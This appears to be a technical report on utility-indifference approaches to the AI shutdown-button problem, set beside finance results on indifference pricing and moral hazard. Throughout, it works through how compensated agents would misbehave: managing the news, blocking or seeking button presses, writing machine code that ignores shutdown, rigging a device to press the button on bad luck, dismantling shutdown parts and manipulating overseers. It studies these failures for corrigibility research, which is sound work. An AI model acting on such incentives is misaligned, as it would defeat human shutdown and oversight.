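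Theorem 4 shows that the agent is indifferent to the probability of a press, but not that it will leave the button alone. If an action raises v_N by 0.1 and also breaks the button, the agent takes it. Armstrong expected a rebellious AI to ignore the detonator because seizing it would complicate the plan, so his argument holds only if interfering makes the plan harder. Because v_N is conditional on no press, the agent can also raise it by arranging for a press to follow bad news. Soares and colleagues call this flaw "managing the news."

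According to Theorem 5, the agent chooses its first action as a U_N-maximiser would if it were certain that nobody would press the button. Such a maximiser ranks actions by E[U_N | not pressed; a], which is v_N(a) from Theorem 4. If nobody presses the button, U equals U_N, so the second action is also the same. The agent knows the real probability of a press but gives it no weight. It would start a project that succeeds only if the agent keeps running, even if it thought a press 99% likely, and it would accept bets on the button on similarly poor terms.

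Armstrong and O'Rourke prove a related result with a fixed reward. Someone who receives the same amount whenever a coin lands heads, whatever she has bet, will bet on tails at any odds, just like someone who believes heads is impossible. Their theorem requires the event to be unriggable because a fixed reward can give the agent a reason to change the event's probability, as it does in the running example when the payoff is fixed at 0 or 20. If the compensation instead depends on the agent's action, the same equivalence can also hold for a button the agent can influence.

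The construction meets the first of the five desiderata, shutting down after a press, and on one reading the last, pursuing U_N otherwise. It violates the second and third because the agent manages the news, and the fourth because the agent has no incentive to keep the machines it builds responsive to the button. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) reports a later method that satisfies the first three and the last, with an extension for the fourth.

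### The compensation as a price

Set beside the seller's equation V(x + p, −1) = V(x, 0), the definition of f matches it almost term by term. The correspondence follows from the two definitions:

| Seller's indifference price | Compensating reward |
|---|---|
| She has sold the claim | Somebody has pressed the button |
| She has not sold it | Nobody has pressed it |
| Her best trading strategy in each case | The agent's best second action in each case |
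| V(x, 0), her value without the sale | E[U_N \| not pressed; a] |
| V(x, −1), her value after the sale but before payment | E[U_S \| pressed; a] |
| p, the payment that restores her value | f(a), the utility that restores the agent's |

The seller is the closer match because she, like an agent facing shutdown, usually has to be compensated for accepting a burden. When shutdown is worth 20 and f is negative, the agent is like a buyer, who pays for something she wants.

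The investor settles p at the outset, whether or not the claim later pays anything, while the agent receives f only after the button is pressed. This timing makes f more like an insurance payout that covers the whole loss than like the price of a policy.

*Proper value learning through indifference*, another of Armstrong's forum posts, comes closest to treating the compensation as a price. It argues that to persuade someone to change jobs, one should pay them the difference in value between the old job and the new one. Likewise, a donor who thinks Oxfam does a tenth as much good per pound as her favourite charity should agree to redirect £10 from that charity to Oxfam if someone else gives the charity £9. The post then considers what utility an agent should receive for letting its values change from v to w. It first proposes compensating the agent for the loss as measured by its old values,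 as in the job example.

That answer fails if, for example, w is v minus 10. The change would not affect the agent's behaviour, so by its old values the agent loses nothing and receives nothing. But it now scores 10 less in every outcome, so it would resist the change. The second term of f fixes this by subtracting what the agent will expect under its new values. An ordinary price compares two situations using one utility function, but the compensation has to use U_N for one side of the comparison and U_S for the other.

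The most important mismatch is in when the payment is set. As Henderson and Hobson define it, p is a single number that stays the same whichever trading strategy the investor then follows. The investor who paid $4.20 for the claim on the untraded asset has to hedge for it to be worth that much to her. If she doesn't, the claim is worth only $3.80 to her, and she gets no refund of the 40-cent difference.

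Suppose the price did adjust to her hedge, so that she paid $4.20 if she hedged as well as possible and $3.80 if she did not hedge. She would be equally well off either way and would have no reason to hedge. The agent's compensation adjusts in this way, because f(a) is recalculated for each first action.

A small change to the running example shows why the compensation has to depend on the action. Let U_S be 0 for an ordinary shutdown, and suppose that while seeking the press the agent can also arrange a tidier shutdown, for which U_S is 5. With a fixed compensation of 10, seeking the press would be worth 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 15, or 14.4, compared with 10 for leaving the button alone. With f(a), the compensation falls to 4, and seeking the press is worth 9. The agent then gains nothing from a tidier shutdown, so it will not arrange one even if doing so would lower U_N only slightly.

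## A compensation that must change as beliefs and preferences change

A payment that keeps an agent away from its shutdown button today may give it a reason to interfere tomorrow. In the running example, the agent expected a utility of 10 if nobody pressed the button, and a fixed shutdown payoff of 10 was enough to stop it from interfering. Suppose that, before it acts, news about its work raises the 10 to 15 or lowers it to 5. The chances of a press are still 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9 for the three actions below, and interfering still costs 1 if nobody presses. The agent's expected utilities are now:

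| News | Leaves the button alone | Blocks the press | Seeks the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| Good | 12.5 | 13.6 | 10.4 |
| Bad | 7.5 | 4.6 | 9.4 |

The agent blocks the button after good news and tries to get it pressed after bad news. No other fixed payoff would work in both cases, because it would have to lie between 12.75 and 15.25 after good news and between 2.75 and 5.25 after bad news. The compensation therefore has to change with the agent's beliefs.

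An investor's price for a claim also changes with new information, and it may change with her attitude to risk. Finance research on how prices at different dates can be consistent with each other treats these two kinds of change very differently.

### Valuing a claim in stages

Suppose a claim pays $10 if two coin tosses, one tonight and one tomorrow, both come up heads. No traded asset's price is correlated with the tosses, and the investor again has exponential utility with γ = 0.1. This one-in-four chance of $10 is worth $1.72 to her.

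She could also value the claim in stages. If tonight's toss comes up heads, she will hold an even chance of $10, which is worth $3.80, and if it comes up tails, she will hold nothing. An even chance of $3.80 is worth $1.72 today, so the two methods agree. Time consistency means that valuing a claim directly today gives the same answer as valuing today what it will be worth at a later date.

The value still rises on average, from $1.72 at the start to $1.90 after the first toss and a payoff of $2.50 at the end, because each toss removes some of the risk for which she wanted a discount. Consistency requires only that today's value already account for these changes.

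Mania and Schweizer (2005), in *Dynamic Exponential Utility Indifference Valuation*, prove the same property for a seller who can trade continuously. They define her indifference value at every date, where most earlier work had defined it only at the start. Their proof uses dynamic programming, which solves a long problem backwards, one stretch at a time:

1. A trading strategy that is optimal at the outset is still optimal at every later date, given what has happened by then.
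2. The seller can therefore replace the claim with its value at some later date, hedge only until that date, and get the same answer today.
3. Once that date arrives, the value is a known sum, so nothing remains to be priced at that point.

The first step holds because she judges final wealth by the same utility function throughout. News changes what she expects, but her original plan already specified what to do after each piece of news.

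In their paper on the valuation algorithm, Musiela and Zariphopoulou reach the same result for a market that moves in discrete steps. They consider time consistency indispensable to any pricing theory, and note that it is not obvious for non-linear prices. They also warn that applying their one-period formula once to a span of several periods generally gives the wrong price. That shortcut would suit an investor who watched only the share until the end, but their investor also sees the untraded asset move and adjusts her hedge as she goes.

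### When the investor's attitude to risk changes

Now suppose that the investor's γ will double to 0.2 after the first toss. If that toss comes up heads, the claim will be worth only $2.83 to her. The two methods no longer agree, because at today's γ an even chance of $2.83 is worth $1.32, but valuing the original claim directly still gives $1.72.

*Utility Indifference Pricing: A Time Consistent Approach* (Pirvu and Zhang, 2018) studies an investor with this problem. The market switches at random between a bull state and a bear state, and she is more risk-averse in the bear state. At each date she evaluates her final wealth using her risk aversion γ in the current state, even though she knows the state may change.

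As a result, she makes plans that she later abandons. When she has no claim to hedge, the amount she wants to hold in the share is inversely proportional to γ. If she plans in a bull market to hold $600 in the share next month, and by then a bear market has raised her γ by 20%, she will want to hold only $500.

Pirvu and Zhang treat her as a series of selves, one for each trading date, who play a game against each other. They again solve it backwards. The last self chooses the best holding for her own γ. The self before her takes that choice as given and chooses only the current holding, and so on back to the present. Each self does the best she can given what her successors will do, so none wants to depart from the plan. The seller's price is the extra wealth that makes her equally well off with and without the claim when she follows such plans.

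They test the effect on a one-year call option, with daily trading in a share whose correlation with the untraded asset is 0.2. If γ is 20% higher in a bear market and the year begins in one, the seller's price is 7% to 23% higher than it would be without switching, depending on the initial level of risk aversion.

If γ is the same in both states, the game produces the ordinary optimal strategy, and each date's price can be calculated from the next date's. Pirvu and Zhang derive that recursion only for constant γ. The coin example shows why the recursion fails in general. The example involves no trading, so the game has no trading plan to correct, and the valuations of $1.72 and $1.32 still differ. The game gives the investor a plan she will follow without making her valuations at different dates consistent.

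### Preferences without a fixed horizon

An ordinary utility function applies to wealth at one chosen date, the horizon. Anthropelos (2011), in *Forward Exponential Performances*, considers this one of the method's main flaws. The investor has no consistent way to extend the horizon, cannot value a claim that matures after it, and cannot revise her preferences before it arrives.

A forward performance process starts from the present instead. The investor chooses a utility function for today and a rule that supplies one for every later date. If U_t is her utility function at date t, the rule has to satisfy

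U_t(x) = max E[U_s(X_s)] for every later date s,

where X_s is her wealth at s and the maximum is over all the ways she could trade from wealth x at date t. The best strategy then keeps her expected utility level, and no strategy can raise it. Musiela and Zariphopoulou introduced the idea. Henderson and Hobson studied the same class of preferences and, as Tahvildari (2018), in *Forward indifference valuation and hedging of basis risk under partial information*, notes, called them "horizon-unbiased".

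In the exponential case, the utility function at date t is

U_t(x) = −e^(−γ_t x + A_t).

The offset A_t accounts for the opportunities the market has offered so far. Suppose that γ is constant and the share has an annual Sharpe ratio (expected return above the interest rate, divided by volatility) of 0.5. A year of optimal trading multiplies the investor's expected exponential utility by 0.88, which is an improvement because that utility is negative. The offset multiplies it by 1.13, which cancels the improvement exactly. A given sum therefore gives her slightly less utility at the end of the year than at the start, because she has had a year in which to add to it.

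The investor's risk aversion can also change, within limits. Anthropelos uses a theorem by Gordan Žitković, which requires her risk tolerance, 1/γ_t, to equal the value of a portfolio she could hold. With γ = 0.1 per dollar, her tolerance is $10, so it has to move as a $10 investment could. If it moves in proportion to the share price, and the price goes from $100 to $120 or $80, her tolerance becomes $12 or $8, and her γ becomes 0.083 or 0.125. She is then more cautious after the price falls, like the investor in a bear market. But the market state in Pirvu and Zhang's model has its own random process, which no portfolio tracks, so their investor's preferences do not meet the condition.

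Anthropelos shows that, when the condition holds, indifference values are time-consistent even though γ changes. The marginal price, which applies to very small quantities, is also the claim's expected payoff under a pricing measure that is the same for every maturity. With ordinary exponential utility, that measure depends on the horizon.

### Learning the growth rates

All these investors know the probabilities of future prices. Real investors have to estimate them, and growth rates are especially hard to estimate. Tahvildari repeats a calculation by Monoyios for a share with an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.5. An investor would need about 1,537 years of prices to be 95% confident that an estimate of this ratio was within 0.05 of the true value. The model takes volatility and correlation as known. These are much easier to measure because investors can estimate them from frequent price movements.

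The investor starts with a normal distribution for each asset's Sharpe ratio and updates it as prices arrive, using the Kalman–Bucy filter, a technique from signal processing. If both assets start with a variance of z, it falls to z/(1 + zt) after t years. Learning is slow, since an initial standard deviation of 0.2 means a variance of 0.04, which takes 25 years to halve.

The filter replaces each unknown constant with a current estimate, so the investor can solve the problem as if she had full information. Her estimates will change, but she cannot predict in which direction, because today's estimate is the average of tomorrow's possible estimates. Learning of this kind therefore does not make her abandon her plan. However, she must commit to one initial distribution, which she cannot do if she is unable to choose between rival models.

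Partial information also makes the choice between ordinary and forward utility matter more. Tahvildari explains that with ordinary exponential utility, the price uses the minimal entropy measure, the pricing measure closest to the real probabilities by a standard definition of distance. With forward utility, it uses the minimal martingale measure, which keeps the investor's current estimate of the risk that is unrelated to the share.

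### A correction that follows the agent's beliefs

An agent's compensation can change with news in a similar way. Armstrong's original method calculates a separate correction for each history up to the random event that sets off the explosives. News divides one history into several more detailed ones. His definition implies that balancing the event's two outcomes in every detailed history also balances them in the original one, as long as the event's probability is the same whatever the news.

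In the running example, let U_S be 0 and let good and bad news be equally likely. The agent needs a compensation of 15 after good news and 5 after bad news, which average to the 10 it needs before the news arrives. If a press had probability 0.9 after good news and 0.1 after bad news, most worlds without a press would be worlds with bad news, and the compensation calculated beforehand would be 6 instead of 10. A quantum trigger, which Armstrong prefers, would rule out this kind of link between the news and the press.

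Armstrong and O'Rourke apply the same idea to a change of goals. Their agent pursues a reward function R until a set time and a different one, R′, afterwards. At the change it receives the corrective reward

C = V*(R) − V(R′).

V*(R) is the most R the agent could have expected from that point on if its goal had stayed the same. V(R′) is what it expects to receive under its new goal, given how it will actually behave. Both depend on the whole history up to the change, so C reflects any news that has arrived.

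Their Theorem 17 shows that an agent maximising R′ + C acts optimally for R before the change and optimally for R′ after it. After the change, C no longer affects any choice, just as f(a) does not after a press. Before the change, the agent expects

V(R′) + V*(R) − V(R′) = V*(R),

averaged over the histories that might occur. The new reward cancels, and the agent does best by preparing to earn as much R as possible.

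In the concert example, the robot's goal changes from judging ages at the door to serving drinks. The correction cancels the points the robot expects from serving drinks, leaving only the penalties for mistakes at the door. Judging ages by appearance loses an average of 1/300 of a point per guest, while giving everyone a wristband loses 1/200. The robot therefore judges ages as well as it can. After its goal changes, it still serves anyone who has a wristband.

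Armstrong and O'Rourke stress that the designers must use the agent's own probabilities in these calculations, even if they are wrong. In the button example, suppose the designers have seen good news that the agent has not, and set the payment at 15 while the agent still expects 10 from its work. The agent then expects 12.5 from leaving the button alone and 14.4 from trying to get it pressed.

The corrective reward closely resembles the forward performance rule. Both replace one utility function with another and add an offset that keeps the best expected value the same across the change. The offset is A_t for the investor and C for the agent. This comparison is this report's own inference from the definitions.

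### The agent's view of its own recalculations

An agent that recalculates its compensation must also have some attitude to its future recalculations. According to the article on utility indifference on Arbital, a website of reference articles on AI alignment, both available attitudes cause trouble. The article credits this argument to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein, who co-wrote the 2015 paper on corrigibility. They apply it to Armstrong's first proposal, in which the compensation θ is the best expected U_N minus the best expected U_S.

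The agent might judge the future by today's θ. In the running example, θ is 10 today and will be 15 or 5 once the news arrives. A later self that recalculates will leave the button alone in both cases. That is worth 12.5 after good news and 7.5 after bad news by today's θ, or 10 on average. A later self that kept θ at 10 would block the button after good news and try to get it pressed after bad news, for an average of 11.5. The agent would therefore give up as much as 1.5 today to stop its later self from recalculating.

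Pirvu and Zhang resolve this conflict between successive selves by treating it as a game. Their solution assumes that the investor cannot bind her later selves, so each self has to accept what the next will do. An agent that can rewrite its own code could bind its later selves and so avoid this compromise.

Alternatively, the agent's utility function can include the future values of θ, so that the agent anticipates them. This removes the conflict, but it also makes the agent indifferent to what happens after the button is pressed. Suppose an action now would make a later shutdown worth −100 instead of 0. The agent's compensation would rise from 10 to 110, so it would still expect a total of 10. It therefore acts as if U_N were its whole utility function and has no reason to maintain its shutdown equipment. Arbital's article traces the problem to the minus sign before U_S in the definition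 of θ, and offers the maxim "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function".

The corrective reward takes this second course, and the first half of Theorem 17 describes the same behaviour as a success. Whether the behaviour is a success depends on the change. A robot at the door should ignore the drinks it will serve later, because its interest in them corrupted its judgement. But an agent that might have to shut down should probably consider how the shutdown will go.

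### Which changes each method can handle

New information under one utility function is the easier kind of change. A change of utility function always needs something extra:

| Method | New information | Change of utility function |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed payment | Fails | Fails |
| Exponential indifference value | Stays consistent | Fails if risk aversion changes |
| Equilibrium between successive selves | Stays consistent if risk aversion is constant | The investor keeps to her plan, but her values at different dates may disagree |
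| Forward exponential value | Stays consistent | Stays consistent if a portfolio can reproduce her risk tolerance |
| Corrective reward | Works if it follows the agent's own beliefs | Works for a planned change to any R′, which the agent ignores beforehand |

The methods in the last two rows make opposite trade-offs. Forward performance restricts how the investor's preferences can change, but she can still care about doing well by her future preferences because A_t depends on the market and not on her own trades, so the offset does not shrink when she trades well. The corrective reward works with any new goal, but it depends on what the agent has done. Anything the agent does to improve its prospects under R′ lowers C by the same amount.

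An agent's compensation would be more like A_t if it changed with the news but not with the agent's actions. After good news the payment would be 15 whatever the agent did, and it would leave the button alone, since blocking a press would be worth only 14.1 and seeking one only 14.9. The agent would also care again about how its shutdown went. But it would then again have a reason to seek a press whenever doing so allowed a much tidier shutdown, which is why f(a) depends on the agent's actions.

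## Machines that ignore the shutdown command

A compensated agent has no reason to care how its shutdown goes, because the compensation makes up for any damage. This matters most when the agent builds something that can keep running after the agent has stopped. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that is starting a construction project and must write the software for its heavy machinery.

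### Fast code and obedient code

Suppose the agent can write one of two programs. With the fast code, the machines ignore the shutdown command and carry on working after a press. With the obedient code, they come safely to a halt, but the work goes slightly more slowly because they have to keep checking for the command. The numbers are illustrative:

| | Fast code | Obedient code |
|---|---|---|
| U_N if nobody presses the button | 10 | 9.9 |
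| U_S if somebody does | −100 | 0 |
| Compensation f | 110 | 9.9 |
| Total after a press | 10 | 9.9 |

If there were a 50% chance that somebody would press the button, an agent without compensation would expect −45 from the fast code and 4.95 from the obedient code, so it would write the obedient code. The compensated agent writes the fast code, because it gets 10 from the fast code and 9.9 from the obedient code whether or not somebody presses the button. If the runaway machines did damage worth a million instead of 100, its compensation would be 1,000,010 and it would still write the fast code.

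Theorem 6 in the 2015 paper states the general result. Let v_S(a) be the utility the agent expects under U_S if somebody presses the button after action a, just as v_N(a) is what it expects if nobody does. If v_N is higher for action a than for action b by g, and v_S is lower by L, then the agent prefers a, however small g and however large L.

The proof follows from Theorem 4, which shows that the agent ranks its first actions by v_N alone. Action a is therefore worth g more to the agent than action b. L cancels because the compensation, f(a) = v_N(a) − v_S(a), rises by as much as v_S falls.

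The agent is indifferent to whether the machines it builds obey the shutdown command, so it would write obedient code if that code also did the job better. But a shutdown routine usually takes some time to write and some computing power to run, and the agent will not give up even a tiny amount of either to include one. Soares and colleagues add that the same holds when the agent acquires hardware, starts new processes or rewrites its own source code.

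They also point out that the design requires this behaviour. An agent that acts exactly like a U_N-maximiser until somebody presses the button has to write the fast code, because a U_N-maximiser would. The fourth desideratum (successors that obey shutdown commands) therefore conflicts with the fifth (maximising U_N in all other respects), unless someone decides how much U_N the agent should give up to keep its machines obedient. "Any amount" is a poor answer, because the agent might then spend resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

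### Why insurers leave part of a loss uncovered

Insurers call this problem moral hazard: people with insurance have less reason to be careful. Suppose a fire would do $100,000 of damage to a house and has a 2% chance of happening this year. Having the chimney swept costs $100 and lowers the chance to 1%. This reduces an uninsured owner's expected loss by $1,000, so she has it done. If her policy covers the whole loss, sweeping the chimney saves her nothing, so she keeps the $100.

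Arnott and Stiglitz (1989) conclude that competitive markets typically offer incomplete insurance because people with complete insurance have no incentive to avoid an accident. If the policy pays only 80% of the damage, a fire costs the owner $20,000. Sweeping the chimney then saves her $200 on average, which is more than the $100 it costs. Leaving aside her dislike of risk, sweeping is worthwhile under any policy that leaves her with more than 10% of the loss. She also gains on average from partial cover, since an insurer who expects a dirty chimney has to charge at least $2,000 for full cover. With 80% cover and a clean chimney, her premium, her share of the damage and the sweeping come to about $1,100, but she has to bear some of the risk she wanted to insure.

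Partial cover is a remedy for insurers who cannot see whether the owner takes care. Shavell's *On Moral Hazard and Insurance* (1979) analyses that case separately from the one where the insurer can observe care. An insurer who could inspect the chimney might offer full cover on condition that the owner keeps it clean.

The agent's compensation already depends on what it did, but it is larger for the worse choice. The agent receives 110 after writing the fast code and only 9.9 after writing the obedient code, whereas an insurer who saw a dirty chimney would pay less. The designers could instead give 9.9 for either program, which is what a careful agent would need. With an even chance of a press, the fast code would then be worth −40.05, so the agent would write the obedient code. But an agent whose machines already ran the fast code would expect −90.1 after a press, so it would have a strong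 incentive to prevent one.

The insurance remedy has this side effect because any loss left uncovered gives the agent a reason both to limit the damage from a shutdown and to prevent the shutdown. An insurer is equally glad if an owner limits the damage from a fire or prevents the fire, but designers want the agent to limit the damage without preventing the shutdown.

Another approach is to strengthen the incentive to take care. *Moral Hazard and Optimal Commodity Taxation* (Arnott and Stiglitz, 1986) shows that correcting the market failure requires taxing some goods differently from others, which could mean a lower tax on smoke alarms. A penalty of more than 0.1 on code without a shutdown routine would have the same effect on the agent. Soares and colleagues expect such penalties to fail with a capable agent, because it would still gain from disobedient code and would look for a kind that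 the penalty does not cover. They compare this approach to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to counteract the heating coil.

### Cancelling 99% of the loss

A variant of Armstrong and O'Rourke's corrective reward works like an insurance policy with partial cover. It cancels only a share 1 − ε of the reward that the agent expects after its goals change, for a small positive ε. They proposed it to discourage the agent from deleting the correction. They do not apply it to subagents or to a button, so the following calculation extends their formula.

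For the shutdown button, the compensation becomes

f(a) = v_N(a) − (1 − ε) × v_S(a).

After a press, the agent's total is v_N(a) + ε × v_S(a). If P is the probability of a press, its expected utility is

v_N(a) + εP × v_S(a).

With ε = 0.01, the agent bears 1% of the shutdown loss, so the fast code costs it 1 after a press:

| Probability of a press | Fast code | Obedient code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
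| 0.1 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| 0.05 | 9.95 | 9.9 |

When the shutdown button has a 50% chance of being pressed, the agent now writes code that obeys the shutdown command. Under this variant, the agent will sacrifice at most 0.5 of U_N to obey and so avoid a shutdown loss of 100.

But if the agent's machines already run the fast code, it will sacrifice up to 0.4 units of utility to cut the probability of a press from 0.5 to 0.1, because doing so raises its expected utility from 9.5 to 9.9. Under full compensation, it would sacrifice nothing. Armstrong and O'Rourke's own agent has no such motive, because its goals change at a set time and it cannot prevent the change.

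If blocking the button lowers its utility by a small enough amount, the agent will even plan to write the fast code and block the button. Suppose blocking cuts the probability of a press to 0.05 and lowers the agent's utility by 0.02. The agent then expects 9.93 from doing both, compared with 9.9 from writing the obedient code. Partial compensation makes the agent less safe in this case, because a fully compensated agent would also write the fast code but would leave the button alone.

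A larger ε makes the fast code less attractive but strengthens the agent's motive to block the button whenever a shutdown would leave it worse off. With ε = 0.1, the agent running the fast code would give up as much as 4, instead of 0.4, to block it.

The obedient agent is indifferent to whether the button is pressed only because its shutdown is worth exactly 0. If shutdown were worth 20, the agent would pay up to 0.08 to raise the probability of a press from 0.5 to 0.9. The designers therefore have to choose the zero point of U_S carefully, which they didn't have to do with full compensation. That may be difficult on a building site. Soares and colleagues ask whether the agent should stop its machines at once, which could endanger people nearby, or dismantle what it has built, which could keep parts of the agent running for days.

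### Reusing the parts of the button

The agent may also save effort by neglecting or dismantling the shutdown equipment. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) studies this in a model of an AI that learns what a person wants from that person's recommendations. The AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 to the person and a risky one equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. One time in ten, a programming error makes the AI count the loss of 50 as a gain of 54, and it then takes the risky action whatever the person recommends. The resulting 5% chance of losing 50 means the AI does the person more harm than good on average.

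If the AI has to pass through a button state, where a command reliably shuts it down, the person can recommend the safe action and then stop the AI if it goes wrong. This strategy is worth 0.9 on average. Carey then lets the AI avoid the button state, and makes the reward for shutting down there equal to what the AI would get by carrying on. The faulty AI still goes there and shuts down if avoiding the state would reduce its reward even slightly. But if avoiding it would increase the reward even slightly, the AI does so, and no strategy gives the person a positive expected result. Carey thinks a small gain is as realistic as a small loss, since the AI might find another use for the button's physical parts or computing power.

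Carey interprets the same model as a case in which the AI removes the components that would carry out a shutdown. He concludes that this form of indifference also fails to preserve shutdown behaviour in subagents. He calls it a very naive version because the AI receives compensation only if it reaches the button state. The compensation f is more thorough, covering every first action, but Theorem 6 shows that it has the same weakness.

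Having an exactly indifferent agent break ties by letting the person decide would not solve the problem either. Carey objects that the agent would then defer whenever its actions could affect the chance of shutdown, which defeats the purpose of giving it autonomy. He would prefer a small shutdown module that engineers can verify, and an agent that has no incentive to damage the module and a small incentive to keep it. The 1 − ε variant provides this small incentive, but it can also give the agent a reason to stop anyone from using the module.

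### Caring about the shutdown but not its probability

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) model the agent's decision to obey separately from whether the agent and all its subagents actually shut down. They prove that utility indifference leads to proper shutdowns under several conditions. One is that the agent can still obey after taking whichever first action is best for its normal goals. On the building site, the fast code breaks this condition because once the agent has written it, the agent can't stop the machines after a press.

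A method called causal indifference, credited to Jessica Taylor, does not need this condition. The agent imagines two worlds, one where an outside force presses the button and one where that force leaves it unpressed. It then chooses the policy with the highest sum of U_S in the first world and U_N in the second. On the building site, the fast code scores 10 − 100 = −90 and the obedient code scores 9.9 + 0 = 9.9, so the agent writes the obedient code.

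Unlike partial cover, this method makes the agent prepare for a shutdown without giving it a reason to change the probability of a press. The agent bears the whole shutdown loss, but its actions have no effect on the button in either imagined world. Adding a constant to U_S doesn't change the agent's choice, but rescaling U_S can. If the designers divided U_S by 10,000, the loss of 100 would shrink to 0.01 and the agent would choose the fast code again.

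Causal indifference still allows the agent to manipulate people for other reasons. In one of Carey and Everitt's examples, a person wants the agent to shut down half the time and says so unless the agent has manipulated them. Manipulation earns the agent a little extra reward, so it manipulates the person, who sometimes fails to ask for a shutdown they want. Their average utility is −¼, compared with 0 if the agent had shut down. Utility indifference produces the same result.

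Carey and Everitt therefore propose making safety a constraint on the agent. It would maximise its task reward only among policies that satisfy three conditions: it always shuts down when told to, the person always asks for a shutdown when that would be better for them, and shutting down does not leave the person worse off on average. The last two conditions refer to the person's true utility function. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that designers who knew that function could simply have the agent maximise it.

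### Putting safety first

Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* does not require the designers to know that function. Its agent has five separate rewards, in strict order of priority:

1. waiting for human approval before acting;
2. keeping the off switch working;
3. telling the truth;
4. avoiding side effects, including any change in the probability that someone uses the switch;
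5. doing its task.

The second and fourth rewards deal separately with the two motives that partial cover combines. The second compares the switch's actual state with the state it would have been in if the agent had done nothing, so the agent gains nothing by checking the switch endlessly.

The agent still maximises a weighted sum, but the gaps between the weights are large enough to enforce the order. If the task is worth between −10 and 10 and every side effect subtracts a full point, weights of 43, 23, 22, 21 and 1 meet the paper's conditions for a single decision. If the fast code counts as a complete failure of the off switch, the agent would lose 23 by writing it and gain 0.1. If the smallest side effect subtracted only a hundredth of a point, the fourth weight would have to exceed 2,000, and the first three would have to be even higher. With an unbounded task reward, no finite weights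 would be enough.

The most obvious drawback is that the agent waits for approval before every action whenever it can. A person would have to approve each step of the construction project, which is close to the loss of autonomy that Carey objected to. The guarantee for subagents also relies on a rule that every program the agent launches inherits the same five rewards. This rule excludes the fast code by assumption, so the agent never has to choose between the two programs.

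Another drawback of Nayebi's theorem for agents that act over many steps is that its conditions require the agent to discount future rewards steeply. Each safety margin must be larger than the most that all later rewards could add or take away. The margin for side effects is at most the fourth weight, while the rewards at a single later step can add up to more than four times that weight. The condition can therefore hold only if the agent values a reward one step away at less than a ninth of the same reward now, and a reward two steps away at less than an eighty-first. Such an agent would have little reason to start a construction project.

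The theorem also allows for errors in what the agent has learned and in how it plans. But with discounting this steep, the theorem's upper limit on the probability of a safety failure grows more than ninefold with each extra step. The limit for ten steps is more than 400 million times the limit for one, so the theorem guarantees nothing unless the errors are almost zero.

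## A coin toss and a device that presses the button

A compensated agent does not care how likely a button press is, but it may care a great deal about the circumstances in which one happens. Soares and colleagues show this with a coin toss that is worth 10 to the agent under U_N if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. The agent can watch the coin land, or it can first build an arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails.

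If it watches, it expects 5. If it builds the arm, the button stays up only when the coin lands heads, so v_N, the utility the agent expects if nothing presses the button, is 10. The compensation then makes a shutdown worth 10 as well:

| Coin | Watches | Builds the arm |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 10 | 10 |
| Tails | 0 | 10, after a shutdown |
| Average | 5 | 10 |

The agent therefore builds the arm, and would do so as long as building it lowered its payoff by less than 5. The coin still lands tails half the time, but tails now leads to a shutdown. The compensation for a shutdown depends on what happens without one, and in those cases the coin has always landed heads.

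The agent's gain depends on how closely presses go together with bad luck. From the definition of a conditional average,

v_N = E[U_N] − Cov(U_N, Press) / (1 − P).

Here P is the probability of a press, and E[U_N] is the average over both results of the coin. The covariance is positive if presses tend to accompany good outcomes and negative if they tend to accompany bad ones. If presses are independent of the coin, the covariance is zero and P drops out, which is the indifference of Theorem 4. With the arm, the covariance is −2.5 and P is 0.5, so v_N rises from 5 to 10.

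Under the formula, the agent also has a reason to prevent presses that follow good news. If an arm pressed the button on heads, v_N would fall to 0, so the agent would give up almost 5 to dismantle the arm. The same incentives arise when people press the button instead of an arm. If the programmers are likely to shut the agent down after something it regards as very good news, it has an incentive to change the programmers. It could also commit itself to doing damage whenever it has bad luck, so that somebody presses the button.

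### The improbability drive

A lottery ticket makes the effect more extreme. Suppose the agent expects 10 from its ordinary work, and a ticket costs 1 and has a one-in-a-million chance of a prize worth 1,000. Buying the ticket alone would lower the agent's expected utility to 9.001. If it also builds a device that presses the button whenever the ticket loses, it expects 1,009, because the button then goes unpressed only if the ticket wins. Arbital's article on utility indifference compares this use of the button to an "improbability drive", a fictional engine from Douglas Adams's novels.

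For the ticket, the device has to be very reliable. If it failed to press the button after one losing ticket in a million, half of the outcomes without a press would be losses, and the agent would expect about 509. If it failed after one in a thousand, nearly all of the outcomes without a press would be losses, and the ticket would no longer be worth buying. For an ordinary coin, the device can be much less reliable. Even if it worked only half the time, it would raise the agent's expectation from 5 to 6.67.

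Soares and colleagues see a resemblance to evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. Someone following it might skip a medical test because people who take it are more often ill. The philosopher David Lewis criticised the theory in 1981 for "an irrational policy of managing the news", a phrase Soares and colleagues borrow in their 2015 paper.

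The agent, however, need not be making Lewis's mistake. The arm causes its compensation to be 10 instead of 5, so an agent that considered only the effects of its actions would build the arm too. The mistake is in the definition of f, which uses what the agent would expect on learning that nothing had pressed the button. It should use what the agent would have received if the same press had not happened. After tails, the first figure is 10 and the second is 0. Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning of the second kind might solve the problem, but they do not develop the idea.

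### When a trader can move the price

Horst and Naujokat (2010), in *Illiquidity and Derivative Valuation*, point out that the usual assumption that an investor's trades don't affect prices suits small investors but not institutions that trade large blocks of shares. An institution that owns cash-settled options may buy the underlying shares just before the options expire to raise the payoff, a practice called punching the close.

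The incentive is easy to calculate in their model. Suppose a trader who is indifferent to risk owns 1,000 contracts, each of which pays her the closing price of a share in cash. Every share she buys during the day raises the price permanently by 1 cent, and buying c shares costs her an extra c cents per share. Her best plan is to buy 500 shares. This raises the price by $5 and the value of her contracts by $5,000, at an extra trading cost of $2,500. She can sell the shares slowly afterwards without losing more, so she makes $2,500. Without the contracts, she would have no reason to buy any shares.

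In *Derivative Security Markets, Market Manipulation, and Option Pricing Theory*, Jarrow (1994) shows by example that adding a derivative to a market can create new ways to manipulate it. He also gives a condition on the share price under which a derivative adds none. The compensating reward is like a derivative in this respect, because it gives the agent a reason to link the button to a coin. An agent with no stake in the button would have no such reason.

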